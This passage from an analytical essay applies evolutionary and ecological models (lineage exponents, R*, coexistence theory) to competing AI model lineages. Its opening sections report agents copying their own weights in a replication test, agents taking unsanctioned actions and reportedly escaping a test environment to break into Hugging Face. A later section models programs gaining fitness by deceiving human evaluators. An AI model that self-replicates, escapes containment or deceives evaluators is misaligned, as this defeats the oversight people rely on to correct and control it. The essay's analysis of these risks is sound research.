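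Müller and colleagues cite this study as evidence of unauthorized self-copying, but the agents were following instructions to replicate. The study tested whether they could do it, not whether they would try unprompted. Müller and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study as showing self-replication without explicit prompting.

Only the open-weight models in Palisade's test copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents have no access to theirs, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open-weight model. If lineage is traced through weights, a Claude agent that succeeded added to Qwen's lineage. A self-spreading system is therefore more likely to begin with a published model, unless someone steals a private one. Boudry expects docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones, but that defence would be weaker if both came from the same base model and shared its flaws.

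Outside controlled tests, there is evidence of agents exceeding their instructions but not of agents founding populations. The *Incident Report* published by Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026 describes a cyber test that gave agents open internet access with some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. A reader's comment below Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes a July case in which agents running OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Moving an operation between online services is different from installing a model's weights elsewhere and keeping the copy running, though the commenter sees the case as functional replication.

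To persist unaided, a lineage must also replace its copies as fast as others remove them. Suppose each copy can make ten attempts to replicate before someone shuts it down. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, each copy leaves half a successor on average and the lineage dies out. At 81 per cent, the success rate in Palisade's test, each copy leaves about eight. Palisade's simulator projected 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, doubling roughly every 53 minutes, but it assumed an unlimited supply of targets. The researchers call that an upper limit, since real copies would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips.

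## How does a faster-growing lineage take over?

A lineage's share of all copies depends on how its growth compares with that of its rivals.

### The arithmetic of takeover

Suppose lineage A multiplies by a factor a each generation and lineage B by a factor b, and neither factor ever changes. After t generations the ratio of their numbers is

A(t)/B(t) = A(0)/B(0) × (a/b)^t

Only a/b affects how the ratio of A to B changes, so A can take over even while both lineages shrink. If A shrinks by 5 per cent a generation and B by 10 per cent, the ratio rises by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, each generation.

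Suppose A starts with 1 per cent of the copies and the ratio of A to B grows by 5 per cent per generation. The ratio starts at 1/99 and reaches 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05 generations, or about 94, when A has half the population. It takes as long again to reach 99, so A has 99 per cent of the population after about 188 generations. A's advantage is constant, but its share is only about 9 per cent after 47 generations, a quarter of the way through.

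How long this takes in years depends on the length of a generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) puts the number of AI generations per human generation at 25 to 120 today, so 94 AI generations would take about 0.8 to 3.8 human generations. A 5 per cent edge is small, though. If A doubled relative to B every generation, it would have half the population within seven generations and 99 per cent within fourteen.

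Biologists use the same formula to measure selection. If it holds, a plot of the logarithm of the ratio against time is a straight line whose slope gives the advantage. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies this method to two strains of a bacterium that lives inside insect cells. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* predicts the outcome of contests between cancer cell lines by subtracting one line's growth rate from the other's.

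That subtraction works only if selection does not depend on how crowded the population is and the competing types do not interact, according to *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*. If two AI models' shares change at a rate that their separate growth doesn't predict, each is probably affecting the other's growth.

### Harris's tree of self-designing programs

Constant growth is a poor assumption for AI systems that help design their successors, because each generation may be better or worse than the last. In 2026 Harris published a mathematical model of this case, in which every possible program is a point on a branching tree and its branches lead to the successors it might design. A program can propose a copy of itself, but once a lineage leaves a program, it never returns to it. Harris contrasts this with DNA mutation, which is random and roughly reversible.

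Humans allocate computing resources, and a program's allocation is its fitness. Suppose a program has fitness 2 and designs successor X with probability 0.7 and successor Y with probability 0.3. In the next generation it contributes 1.4 units of X and 0.6 of Y. The new programs replace the old ones, and humans allocate resources again. Humans therefore determine how many successors a program has, but the program designs them.

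Harris measures a program's long-run success by its *lineage exponent*. This is based on the t-th root of the total number of descendants that one unit of the program has after t generations. If one unit has 1,024 descendants after ten generations, the tenth root is 2, so the lineage has doubled per generation on average. The exponent is the value this average approaches as t grows. A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total already includes everything the descendant's line produces.

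The average may never settle. Harris describes a single unbranching line whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks that lengthen very quickly. If the blocks last 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 generations, starting with fitness 1, the average is about 1.91 at the end of the fourth block and barely above 1 at the end of the fifth. Each new block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so even a very long record of growth does not show what will happen next. Harris therefore defines an upper exponent, the highest level to which the average keeps returning, and a lower exponent, the lowest such level.

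His criteria compare these values. Suppose every program belongs to one of two groups, S or T. If the lower exponent of S exceeds the upper exponent of T, then S takes over, meaning that its share approaches 100 per cent. If the upper exponent of S exceeds that of T but the lower exponent of S does not, then S survives and its share comes close to 100 per cent infinitely often, but T may keep recovering. A group dies out if its upper exponent is below the lower exponent of the root, the program from which the whole tree descends.

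When two branches have the same exponent, smaller differences in fitness decide which one takes over. Harris compares a branch whose fitness is always 1 with another whose fitness is t/(t + 1) at generation t. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second shrinks to 1/t of its starting size by generation t. If the two start at equal size, the second makes up only 1 per cent of the population by generation 99.

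### Winnowing and locking

When every exponent exists, the criteria lead to a process that Harris calls winnowing. A program whose exponent is below the root's may have many descendants for a while, but their share eventually falls to nothing. If exactly one program in each generation has the highest exponent, every program in the distant future will descend from that program. If we treat rival companies' first models as children of an imaginary common root, only companies whose models tie for the highest exponent could keep a lasting share.

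Harris illustrates winnowing with a binary tree. The root has fitness 1, and each program has two equally likely children, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The difference is 1/2 in the first generation and halves in each later one, so fitness stays between 0 and 2. The root's fitter child has fitness 1.5 and an exponent of 2, because its descendants can come arbitrarily close to 2. The other child has fitness 0.5, and even its best descendants only approach 1. The two children start with equal numbers, but the fitter child's lineage makes up 75 per cent of the population after one generation, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

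The same selection continues inside the winning lineage. A line that takes one downward step in the tenth generation loses much less from that step, but its exponent still ends up below 2 and the line dies out. Only programs reached entirely by upward steps have lasting descendants, even though no program ever reaches fitness 2.

Fitness need not rise in the model, because programs can design worse successors. Harris shows that it does rise under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach, average fitness converges on that limit.

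The proof compares locked and unlocked programs. Suppose the fitness limit is 2 and η is 5 per cent. An unlocked program of fitness 2 sends at least 5 per cent of its successors into the locked group, so it leaves at most 1.9 unlocked ones. A locked program of fitness 1.96 leaves 1.96 successors, all locked, so it grows faster. Locked programs close to the limit eventually take over. If fitness has no limit, however, a new program can be so fit that its successors outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though most of those successors are useless.

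Harris's result is about the fitness of the programs that remain, and several lineages can be equally fit. In his model, which leaves out chance, two lines of locked copies with equal fitness would keep constant shares forever. He also notes that two competing branches with opposite oscillations may never produce a single winner, even with locking. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that less fit programs will be lost than that only one lineage will survive.

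A fitter program is not necessarily better for people. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. With locking and a fitness limit, both rise to their maximum. Harris suggests that automated tests without human judgement would weaken selection for deceiving people, although programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

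### Why the fastest copier can lose

Current fitness is a poor guide to which lineage will win. In a hypothetical case, lineages A and B start at the same size. A triples each generation for five generations, after which its successors stop improving the product and its numbers stay constant. B doubles every generation. After five generations A is 7.6 times as large as B, but B overtakes it three generations later, and by generation 15 A has less than 1 per cent of the population. Similarly, a company could win customers this year with a model that is bad at helping to build the next one, and later lose them to a competitor whose models improve faster.

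A faster-copying lineage can also lose if copying errors are frequent enough. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports experiments with small self-copying computer programs. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors, giving one population in each pair a mutation rate four times as high as the other's. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower copier always won once the rate was high enough. The slower type's mutants were still fairly fit, whereas many of the faster type's mutants were not. The researchers called this *survival of the flattest*, because the slower type occupies a low, flat region of fitness and the faster type a sharp peak.

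Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fast lineage leaves 2 successors per copy and a slow one leaves 1.6. Every alteration ruins a successor in the fast lineage, but only half of alterations do so in the slow one, and ruined successors leave no copies. If 10 per cent of successors are altered, the fast lineage leaves 1.8 working successors per copy and the slow one 1.52. At 40 per cent, the figures are 1.2 and 1.28. The slow lineage outgrows the fast one once more than a third of successors are altered.

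Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, tested the idea on two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animal cells. They let each population adapt to the same conditions for about 100 generations. Population A contained the fastest-growing viruses but also many poor ones, while most of population B grew at middling rates. Without chemicals that cause mutations, A outgrew B. The researchers then added one such chemical, 5-fluorouracil, at a range of doses, with twelve repeats at each. B did steadily better against A as the dose rose, and outgrew it above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second such chemical had a similar effect.

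The researchers also tested whether B tolerated mutations better. They bred 24 lines from each population, picking viruses at random so that harmful mutations could build up. Each harmful mutation cut fitness by about 44 per cent in A and 6 per cent in B, while the rate of harmful mutations did not differ significantly between the two. B also carried more mutations than A after treatment, which suggests that its advantage did not come from keeping the chemical out of its genes. The experiment is good evidence for this pair of populations, but it cannot show how often such pairs occur.

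A related experiment with viroids, tiny infectious strands of RNA that attack plants, gave the same result. According to *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*, the fast but brittle viroid won in ordinary plants and the slow, robust one won in plants exposed to ultraviolet light. But in simulated contests reported in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in all but one pairing, and that exception was close to the mutation rate at which the steep population would have broken down.

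For AI, the closest parallel to mutation is modification by users, such as fine-tuning or quantization. If one open-weight model keeps its abilities after modification and a better one does not, the first could spread more widely among people who modify models. The virus experiments make this plausible, but they do not show that AI models differ enough in how well they tolerate modification to affect which ones spread.

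Too much stability can also be a handicap. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily, which let it adapt repeatedly. Conditions therefore determine whether lineages gain more from resisting change or from changing quickly. In yeast, short-term fitness "largely but not entirely predicts long-term outcomes", according to the full title of *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*.

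### What if rarity helps?

Harris's takeover result depends on strong simplifications, which he acknowledges. His model assumes that a program's fitness does not depend on how common its rivals are. It also assumes that AI systems do not communicate, form coalitions or change their design strategy in response to the population around them, and that people do not respond to what the systems do. Each program in the model has only one parent, which rules out merging.

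Other models relax some of these assumptions. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, argues that game theory usually takes the set of players as fixed, while theories of replication leave out strategic choice. He argues that AI systems need a theory that combines replication with strategic choice. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, copies earn resources that they can use to make more copies or to provide services to humans. People reward some copies for these services, so a lineage's growth depends partly on human behaviour.

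The replicator equation shows how much this kind of dependence can matter. For two lineages, it is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)

where x is A's share of the population, and f_A and f_B are the growth rates of A and B. If A's rate is always 0.05 higher, x rises towards 1 and B disappears, much as in the earlier calculation.

Now suppose that each lineage's growth rate falls as it becomes more common, by an amount c times its own share. A's advantage over B is then

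f_A − f_B = 0.05 + c(1 − 2x)

The table shows this advantage with no benefit to rarity (c = 0) and with c = 0.10.

| A's share | A's advantage, c = 0 | A's advantage, c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.148 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 99% | 0.05 | −0.048 |

With c = 0.10, A's share rises when it is below 75 per cent and falls when it is above, so the population settles at 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B. Each lineage can grow when rare, so A can no longer eliminate B, although it would still be the better competitor at equal numbers. If c were negative, so that being common helped, the lineage with the larger starting share could win even if it were the worse competitor.

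This is consistent with Harris's criteria, because at the stable mixture the two lineages grow at the same rate and neither has the higher exponent. But measuring each lineage on its own could not have revealed those exponents, because they depend on the mixture. For real AI systems, the equivalent task is to measure how a model's growth varies with its share.

The benefit of rarity also has to be large enough. In this example, B survives only if c is greater than A's basic advantage, and B's share shrinks as the gap between them narrows. With c still at 0.10, an advantage of 0.09 would leave B with 5 per cent of the population, and an advantage of 0.10 or more would eliminate it. If A's successors improve faster than B's, A can therefore take over a mixture that is stable today, even if the benefit of rarity stays the same.

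## Which lineage wins when a resource runs short?

Two lineages that use the same scarce resource affect each other by reducing how much of it is left. Each one's growth depends on the remaining amount, so the lineage that grows fastest when the resource is plentiful can lose once the resource runs low.

### How R* follows from growth

Microbes grow faster with more food, but only up to a limit. The usual description is the Monod equation, which *Microbial resource utilization traits and trade-offs* presents as one of the classical models of how microbes use resources:

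growth rate = μR/(K + R)

Here R is the amount of free resource, μ is the maximum growth rate, and K, the half-saturation constant, is the resource level at which growth reaches half its maximum. A population with a small K grows well even when the resource is scarce. Populations lose members at a rate m, because some die or, in many laboratory cultures, wash out of the vessel.

The population holds steady when growth equals loss, so μR = m(K + R). Solving for R gives the lowest resource level at which the population can just maintain itself, known as R*:

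R* = mK/(μ − m)

If μ is no larger than m, no amount of the resource will sustain the population.

Two hypothetical competitors both lose members at a rate of 0.2 a day. Competitor A has μ = 1 and K = 10, so its R* is 0.2 × 10/0.8 = 2.5. Competitor B has μ = 2 and K = 40, so its R* is 0.2 × 40/1.8, or about 4.4. The table shows their net growth per day at four resource levels.

| Free resource | A | B |
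|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4.4 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −0.08 |

B grows much faster while the resource is abundant, and may be far more numerous for a while. But both populations keep consuming the resource until the free amount falls to 4.4, where B stops growing and A does not. A's continued growth pushes the level towards 2.5, at which B loses about 8 per cent of its members a day. A can also grow when rare, since a few members introduced into a settled population of B would have the resource at 4.4 and multiply, while a few members of B introduced into a settled population of A would die out.

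The result depends on the loss rate. If m rises to 0.8, A's R* becomes 40 and B's about 27, so B wins. The order switches when m passes two thirds, because above that point both populations need a resource level above 20 to hold steady, and B grows faster at those levels. A competitor's R* therefore depends on conditions and is not a fixed measure of its quality.

In 1977 mathematicians proved that among any number of competitors with Monod growth and equal loss rates, the one with the lowest R* outcompetes the rest. Later proofs extended this result to different loss rates and other forms of growth.

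### Testing the rule on algae, bacteria and mosquitoes

R* is useful because a researcher can measure it for each species alone and then predict which species will win when they compete. Tilman (1981) did this in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae* with diatoms, algae that need silicate for their shells and phosphate for growth. He grew each species by itself to find how its growth depended on each nutrient. From these measurements, he predicted that *Asterionella* and *Fragilaria* had identical silicate requirements, and that both needed less silicate than *Synedra* or *Tabellaria*. All four needed similar amounts of phosphate, though *Synedra* needed significantly less than *Tabellaria*.

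He then grew all six pairs at different ratios of silicate to phosphate. The other three species displaced *Tabellaria* at every ratio, as predicted. *Synedra* coexisted with *Asterionella*, and with *Fragilaria*, at intermediate ratios. *Asterionella* and *Fragilaria* persisted together at every ratio, which fits their equal requirements. This is not evidence of stable coexistence, because a species that only equals its rival has no tendency to recover when it becomes rare. Tilman claimed only that the results often agreed with the predictions.

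*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes a related experiment that tested whether the theory could predict a change of winner. Growth measurements on silicate implied that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra ulna* below 20°C and that *Synedra* would displace *Asterionella* above it, and both predictions held.

Hansen and Hubbell's *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition* (*Science*, 1980) came closest to isolating R*. They grew bacteria that depended on the amino acid tryptophan in chemostats, vessels in which fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at a constant rate, so the experimenter sets the loss rate. In the first contest, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* had a higher maximum growth rate than *Escherichia coli*, 0.91 per hour against 0.81, but its K was about a hundred times as large. *E. coli* won, with an R* of about 0.24 micrograms of tryptophan per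 litre against about 22 for *P. aeruginosa*.

In the second contest, two strains of *E. coli* had the same K but different maximum growth rates. The faster strain therefore had the lower R*, and it won. In the third, Hansen and Hubbell added a small dose of an antibiotic that slowed only one of the strains, which made their R* values nearly equal. Both strains persisted for the length of the experiment. Neither K nor maximum growth rate alone predicted the outcomes of all three contests, but the formula combining them did.

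The theory's broader record is good, though uneven. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75 per cent of tests supported the theory, and a later one that found strong support in all but two of 25 studies of phytoplankton, the drifting algae that include diatoms. Algae in flasks suit such tests because the experimenter can make one nutrient scarce and keep everything else plentiful. The theory is harder to test on larger animals. In *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*, Murrell and Juliano (2012) avoided raising mosquito populations to equilibrium by following a single generation of each of three species, from egg to adult, on different amounts of decaying plant and animal matter. An estimate of R* from these data predicted which species were the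 better competitors.

A pattern of winners that matches the theory can have some other cause. *Microbial experiments reveal surprising tradeoff* describes contests among five species of bacteria in which the ranking reversed as the researchers diluted the cultures more heavily. The slowest grower went from the most competitive to the least, and A and B in the invented example behave in the same way. The researchers tested the obvious explanation, that slow growers do relatively better when nutrients are scarce, and it failed, so they went on to look for toxins.

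### Two scarce resources

When lineages compete for one resource, one wins unless rivals tie. With two resources, two lineages can coexist if each needs less of one resource than its rival does and each consumes relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth.

Suppose species A needs a silicate level of 4 and a phosphate level of 1 to hold steady, while species B needs a silicate level of 2 and a phosphate level of 3. If both persist, silicate must settle at 4, where it limits A, and phosphate at 3, where it limits B. Suppose also that A takes up four units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, while B takes up one for one. If A becomes too common, it uses up mainly silicate, which limits A, so it slows its own growth more than B's. Likewise, if B becomes too common, its use of phosphate slows its own growth more than A's.

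If the consumption ratios were reversed, A would use up mainly phosphate and hurt B more than itself, and B would likewise hurt A more than itself. Whichever species was established first would then exclude the other, which ecologists call a *priority effect*.

Coexistence also depends on supply. In this example the two species coexist only if the supply above the settled levels contains between one and four units of silicate for each unit of phosphate. A supply of 24 units of silicate and 13 of phosphate leaves 20 and 10 above those levels, a ratio of two, and produces twice as much of B as of A. At ratios above four, phosphate falls below the level B needs and A wins, while B wins at ratios below one. This is the resource-ratio hypothesis, and Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list controlled experiments on it with bacteria, phytoplankton, zooplankton and land plants.

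### How many competitors can a set of resources support?

The same reasoning applies to more competitors and resources. At a steady state, every competitor's net growth must be zero, so each competitor sets one condition on the resource levels. Two competitors on one resource would need its level to be 2.5 and 4.4 at once. With two resources, two levels can adjust, which is enough to meet two competitors' conditions, but a third competitor adds a condition that the levels could meet only by coincidence. So the number of competitors at a steady state cannot exceed the number of limiting factors, which include resources and anything else, such as a predator, that holds populations back and responds to their size.

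Armstrong and McGehee (1980) describe how several ecologists reached results of this kind by extending Volterra's equations to more than one resource. They link this work to the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who agreed with Hardin that the principle was useful even though no observation could refute it.

The result assumes that numbers stay constant, that growth depends only on the factors counted, and that these factors are the same throughout the environment. It therefore does not rule out coexistence when numbers keep changing. Levin's 1970 proof also assumed that growth increases linearly with each limiting factor. Later mathematicians dropped this assumption and found a model in which any number of species can persist on four resources. A fast grower and a frugal one can also coexist on a single resource that swings between scarce and plentiful.

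The number of resources is only an upper limit on how many competitors can coexist. Ten resources can still support only one species if that species has the lowest R* for all ten.

Garvey and Fowler (2024) argue in *The Principle of Competitive Survival* that competition for resources does not cause exclusion. They modelled any number of populations competing for any number of resources, tracked how much the populations consumed, and found that the state in which all of them coexist is always stable. In the classical model, by contrast, strong enough competition eliminates all but one population. Garvey and Fowler suggest the models differ because the classical one really describes "antagonism, aggression and warfare".

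The criticism is fair for Volterra's equations, where a single coefficient stands for the harm one species does to another, whether it eats the other's food or attacks it. It doesn't apply to R*. Competitor A in the example only eats, and B still starves. Hansen and Hubbell's *E. coli* likewise displaced *Pseudomonas*, as predicted from each species' own tryptophan requirement. Garvey and Fowler's theorem shows that the conclusion depends on how a model represents growth and consumption, but it does not account for these experimental results.

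Their distinction is still useful for AI. A company that wins customers by selling the same work for less competes as A does, while one that signs exclusive contracts with chip suppliers, or whose agents sabotage a rival's servers, is closer to waging warfare in Garvey and Fowler's sense. Its winning would be weak evidence of which lineage needs less of the resource.

### Break-even price as R*

Mathematicians also call R* the *break-even concentration*. The closest equivalent for an AI lineage that pays for its own computing is a break-even price, the lowest price for its work at which the number of its copies holds steady. The resource is paying work that nobody has yet taken, and the price measures how scarce that work is. In the earlier example, the break-even prices were the copies' hourly costs of $2 and $1.50, and the lineage with the lower price displaced the other, just as the competitor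 with the lower R* does.

The formula for R* also suggests that traits other than running costs matter. A lineage with a high μ can add copies quickly when work is plentiful, perhaps because its owner has spare chips and a large sales force. A lineage with a low K finds enough work even when little is available. A lineage with a high m loses copies or customers quickly and has to replace them. When customers switch models every few months, m is high, and a lineage that wins customers fast may beat one that is cheaper to run but slow to sell. When contracts last for years, the cheaper lineage has the better chance.

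A diatom's silicate requirement doesn't fall as diatoms multiply, but a lineage's break-even price often falls with scale because training costs a fixed sum. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on training successors and $1.50 an hour on running copies. If it sells 50 million hours a year, it must charge $3.50 an hour to cover both, but at 200 million hours $2 is enough. A lineage with a lower running cost can therefore fail to grow when rare because it has too few customers to pay for its training. In that case, comparing break-even prices at the rivals' current sizes would wrongly identify the larger one as the better competitor at any size.

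The other difference is that customers buy finished work. Suppose one model costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, and another costs 15 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. A completed task costs 20 cents on average with the first and about 17 with the second. If a person must also spend a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $2.20 and $1.28. The second model has the lower break-even price in both cases, and its advantage is larger when checking is included.

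### Which AI resources are separate?

AI systems need chips, electricity, data and customers who trust them. These are four separate limiting factors unless money can be used to exchange one for another.

Chips and electricity are the clearest case. If an operator can buy more of both at a steady price, the lineage with the lower total bill wins, however it divides the spending. If the quantities are fixed, a mix of lineages can do more work than either alone. For example, a data centre might have 1,200 chips and a 1,200-kilowatt grid connection, neither of which can expand this year. A copy of lineage A uses one chip and two kilowatts, a copy of B uses two chips and one kilowatt, and both do the same work. The centre can run 600 copies of either lineage alone, or 400 of each together, for a total of 800. Each lineage needs less of one input than the other does and uses more of the input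 that limits it, as the two-resource case requires. If the grid connection became unlimited, the operator would do best with 1,200 copies of A and none of B.

Separate inputs can therefore support different lineages while the supply of each input is fixed, but this support weakens when investment relieves either shortage. Export controls could make the separation last longer, since a lineage that runs well on chips made in one country would keep an advantage there that its rivals could not buy. The example also requires lineages to differ in how they use chips and power. Models built in similar ways for the same processors probably differ much less than A and B.

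A developer can license some data, such as a newspaper archive, and so can a rival with the same budget. Other data, such as a hospital's patient records, may be unavailable at any price, and whoever has access to it has a separate resource. Unlike silicate, data isn't used up. A record that trains one model can train another unless a contract or law prevents it, so a shared data set does not limit its users the way a shared stock of food does.

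Trust takes time to earn, but one lineage can gain it without taking any from another. The lineages compete instead for the budgets of the customers who grant it. If hospitals accept only models that have passed a clinical audit, an audited lineage can survive on their spending even if it charges more than unaudited competitors. Customer groups of this kind are probably the most important separate resources for AI, because a lineage cannot use money from one group to buy access to another. But if the leading general-purpose model passes the audit, the hospitals' budgets become part of the same resource as other customers' budgets.

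### How fast is the break-even price falling?

R* stayed the same throughout the contest in Tilman's flasks, but the lowest price at which anyone can supply a given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly. Estimates of how quickly differ depending on what is counted.

In its 2025 analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, the research group Epoch AI tracked the price per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge, of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about fortyfold a year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was unsure that they would continue.

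*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark and found a slower decline, of around five to ten times a year for a given level of performance. This cost depends on the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, and reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, on seven benchmarks, and $109 running the older GPT-4o. O1 had produced about eight times as many tokens.

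Cost per task is the better measure for predicting which lineage wins, because it is closer to what a customer pays for. But a benchmark question is easier to price than a real job, which may include failed attempts and human checking. Posted prices also differ from costs by a profit or loss that outsiders rarely see. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models to limit the effect of changing profit margins. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold annual improvement to better algorithms.

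If a model's running cost starts at half the going price for its level of performance and never falls, the model becomes unprofitable in a little over five months under the estimate that prices fall fivefold a year, and in about two months under the fiftyfold estimate. A lineage's survival then depends more on how often its developer releases cheaper successors than on its current costs. These estimates date from 2025, and such a steep trend is a weak guide to later years.

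### Subsidy

The prediction assumes that a lineage's revenue must cover its costs, but many AI systems are subsidized. Investors fund their losses, cloud companies support models that bring in other business, and governments may pay for a national model that is more expensive than a foreign one.

In the earlier example, one lineage costs $2 an hour to run and its rival costs $1.50. If investors pay 80 cents towards each hour of the first, it can expand until the price falls to $1.20. The rival, which uses fewer resources for the same work, then loses 30 cents on every hour and shrinks. An observer who took the $1.20 price as evidence of efficiency would wrongly conclude that the first lineage was more efficient. The outcome depends on cost minus subsidy, and the subsidy can end at any time.

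Funding is itself a resource, so subsidies can also preserve variety when lineages have different funders. If a government insists on a domestic model and a charity pays for one that serves languages with few speakers, each lineage has support that a cheaper rival cannot take. But if every lineage relies on the same few investors, and those investors support whichever has the most users, competition for funding may eliminate lineages faster than competition for customers would.

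## What allows unequal rivals to coexist?

Most rivals share some but not all of their resources. Two AI lineages may serve many of the same customers, while each also has some that the other serves badly, and one may be cheaper or more capable almost everywhere. Whether the weaker lineage lasts depends on how much the two overlap and how much they differ in strength. The ecologist Peter Chesson developed a way to weigh these two factors against each other, now known as modern coexistence theory.

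The theory divides the mechanisms that help competitors coexist into two classes. A *stabilizing mechanism* makes each competitor limit its own growth more than it limits its rival's. An *equalizing mechanism* reduces differences in *average fitness*, meaning how well each competitor withstands competition overall. Chesson argued in a 2000 review that stable coexistence requires stabilizing mechanisms. Equalizing mechanisms help by reducing a fitness gap that might otherwise be too large for the stabilizing ones to overcome.

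### The condition for two competitors

The mathematics begins with the competition equations of Lotka and Volterra:

growth rate of 1 = r₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

growth rate of 2 = r₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, growth rates are per member, and r is a population's growth rate without competition. Each coefficient α is the proportion by which one unit of a population reduces r. The first subscript marks the population affected, and the second marks the population causing the effect. So α₂₁ is the effect of competitor 1 on competitor 2, and α₁₁ is the effect of competitor 1 on itself.

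Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, set out how the theory combines these four coefficients into two quantities. One is *niche overlap*:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

The top of the fraction holds the competitors' effects on each other and the bottom holds their effects on themselves, so ρ is small when each mostly limits itself. The other quantity is the *fitness ratio*:

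κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

This time the numerator contains the effects that competitor 2 suffers, and the denominator contains those that competitor 1 suffers. A ratio above 1 means that competition slows competitor 2 more, so competitor 1 is the stronger competitor. Average fitness in this sense is different from growth rate, because two competitors that have settled into coexistence both have a growth rate of zero, however unequal their κ values are.

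Two competitors can coexist if each can grow when rare. Competitor 2 on its own grows until N₂ = 1/α₂₂. If a few members of competitor 1 are then introduced, they grow at a rate of r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. By the same reasoning, competitor 2 can grow when rare only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. Coexistence therefore requires each competitor to limit itself more than it limits the other.

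Dividing the fitness ratio by ρ gives α₂₂/α₁₂, which must be above 1, so the fitness ratio must be greater than ρ. Multiplying the fitness ratio by ρ gives α₂₁/α₁₁, which must be below 1, so the fitness ratio must be less than 1/ρ. Together these give

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

If ρ is 0.5, two competitors can coexist as long as the stronger has less than twice the other's average fitness. If ρ is 0.9, the stronger can be only about 11 per cent ahead. If ρ is 1, as when two lineages use one resource in the same way, no fitness ratio satisfies the condition for coexistence. This is the exclusion principle. If ρ is above 1 and neither competitor is much stronger, the result is a priority effect.

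Suppose two AI lineages each have a self-limitation of 1, so either would level off at one unit of copies if it had the market to itself. Each unit of lineage 1 reduces lineage 2's growth by 0.9, and each unit of lineage 2 reduces lineage 1's by 0.6. Lineage 1 can enter a market full of lineage 2, growing at 40 per cent of its maximum rate. Lineage 2 can also enter a market full of lineage 1, but at only 10 per cent of its maximum rate. Both persist, at about 0.87 and 0.22 units, a split of 80 to 20.

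Now suppose that a new release makes lineage 1 better at the work lineage 2 depends on, raising its competitive effect on lineage 2 from 0.9 to 1.1. Lineage 2 now shrinks when it is rare instead of growing, so it dies out. The niche overlap between the lineages has risen from 0.73 to 0.81, which lowers the largest fitness ratio that permits coexistence from 1.36 to 1.23, while the actual ratio has risen from 1.22 to 1.35. The table compares these cases with two others.

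| Effect of 1 on 2 | Effect of 2 on 1 | Niche overlap ρ | Fitness ratio | Upper limit 1/ρ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.36 | both persist |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 1.35 | 1.23 | lineage 2 dies out |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.33 | both persist |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | lineage 2 dies out slowly |

In the third case, lineage 1 has three times the average fitness of lineage 2 but cannot eliminate it because the two compete so little. In the fourth, the lineages have almost equal average fitness, but the weaker one disappears because they compete for everything.

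### Why equalizing only delays exclusion

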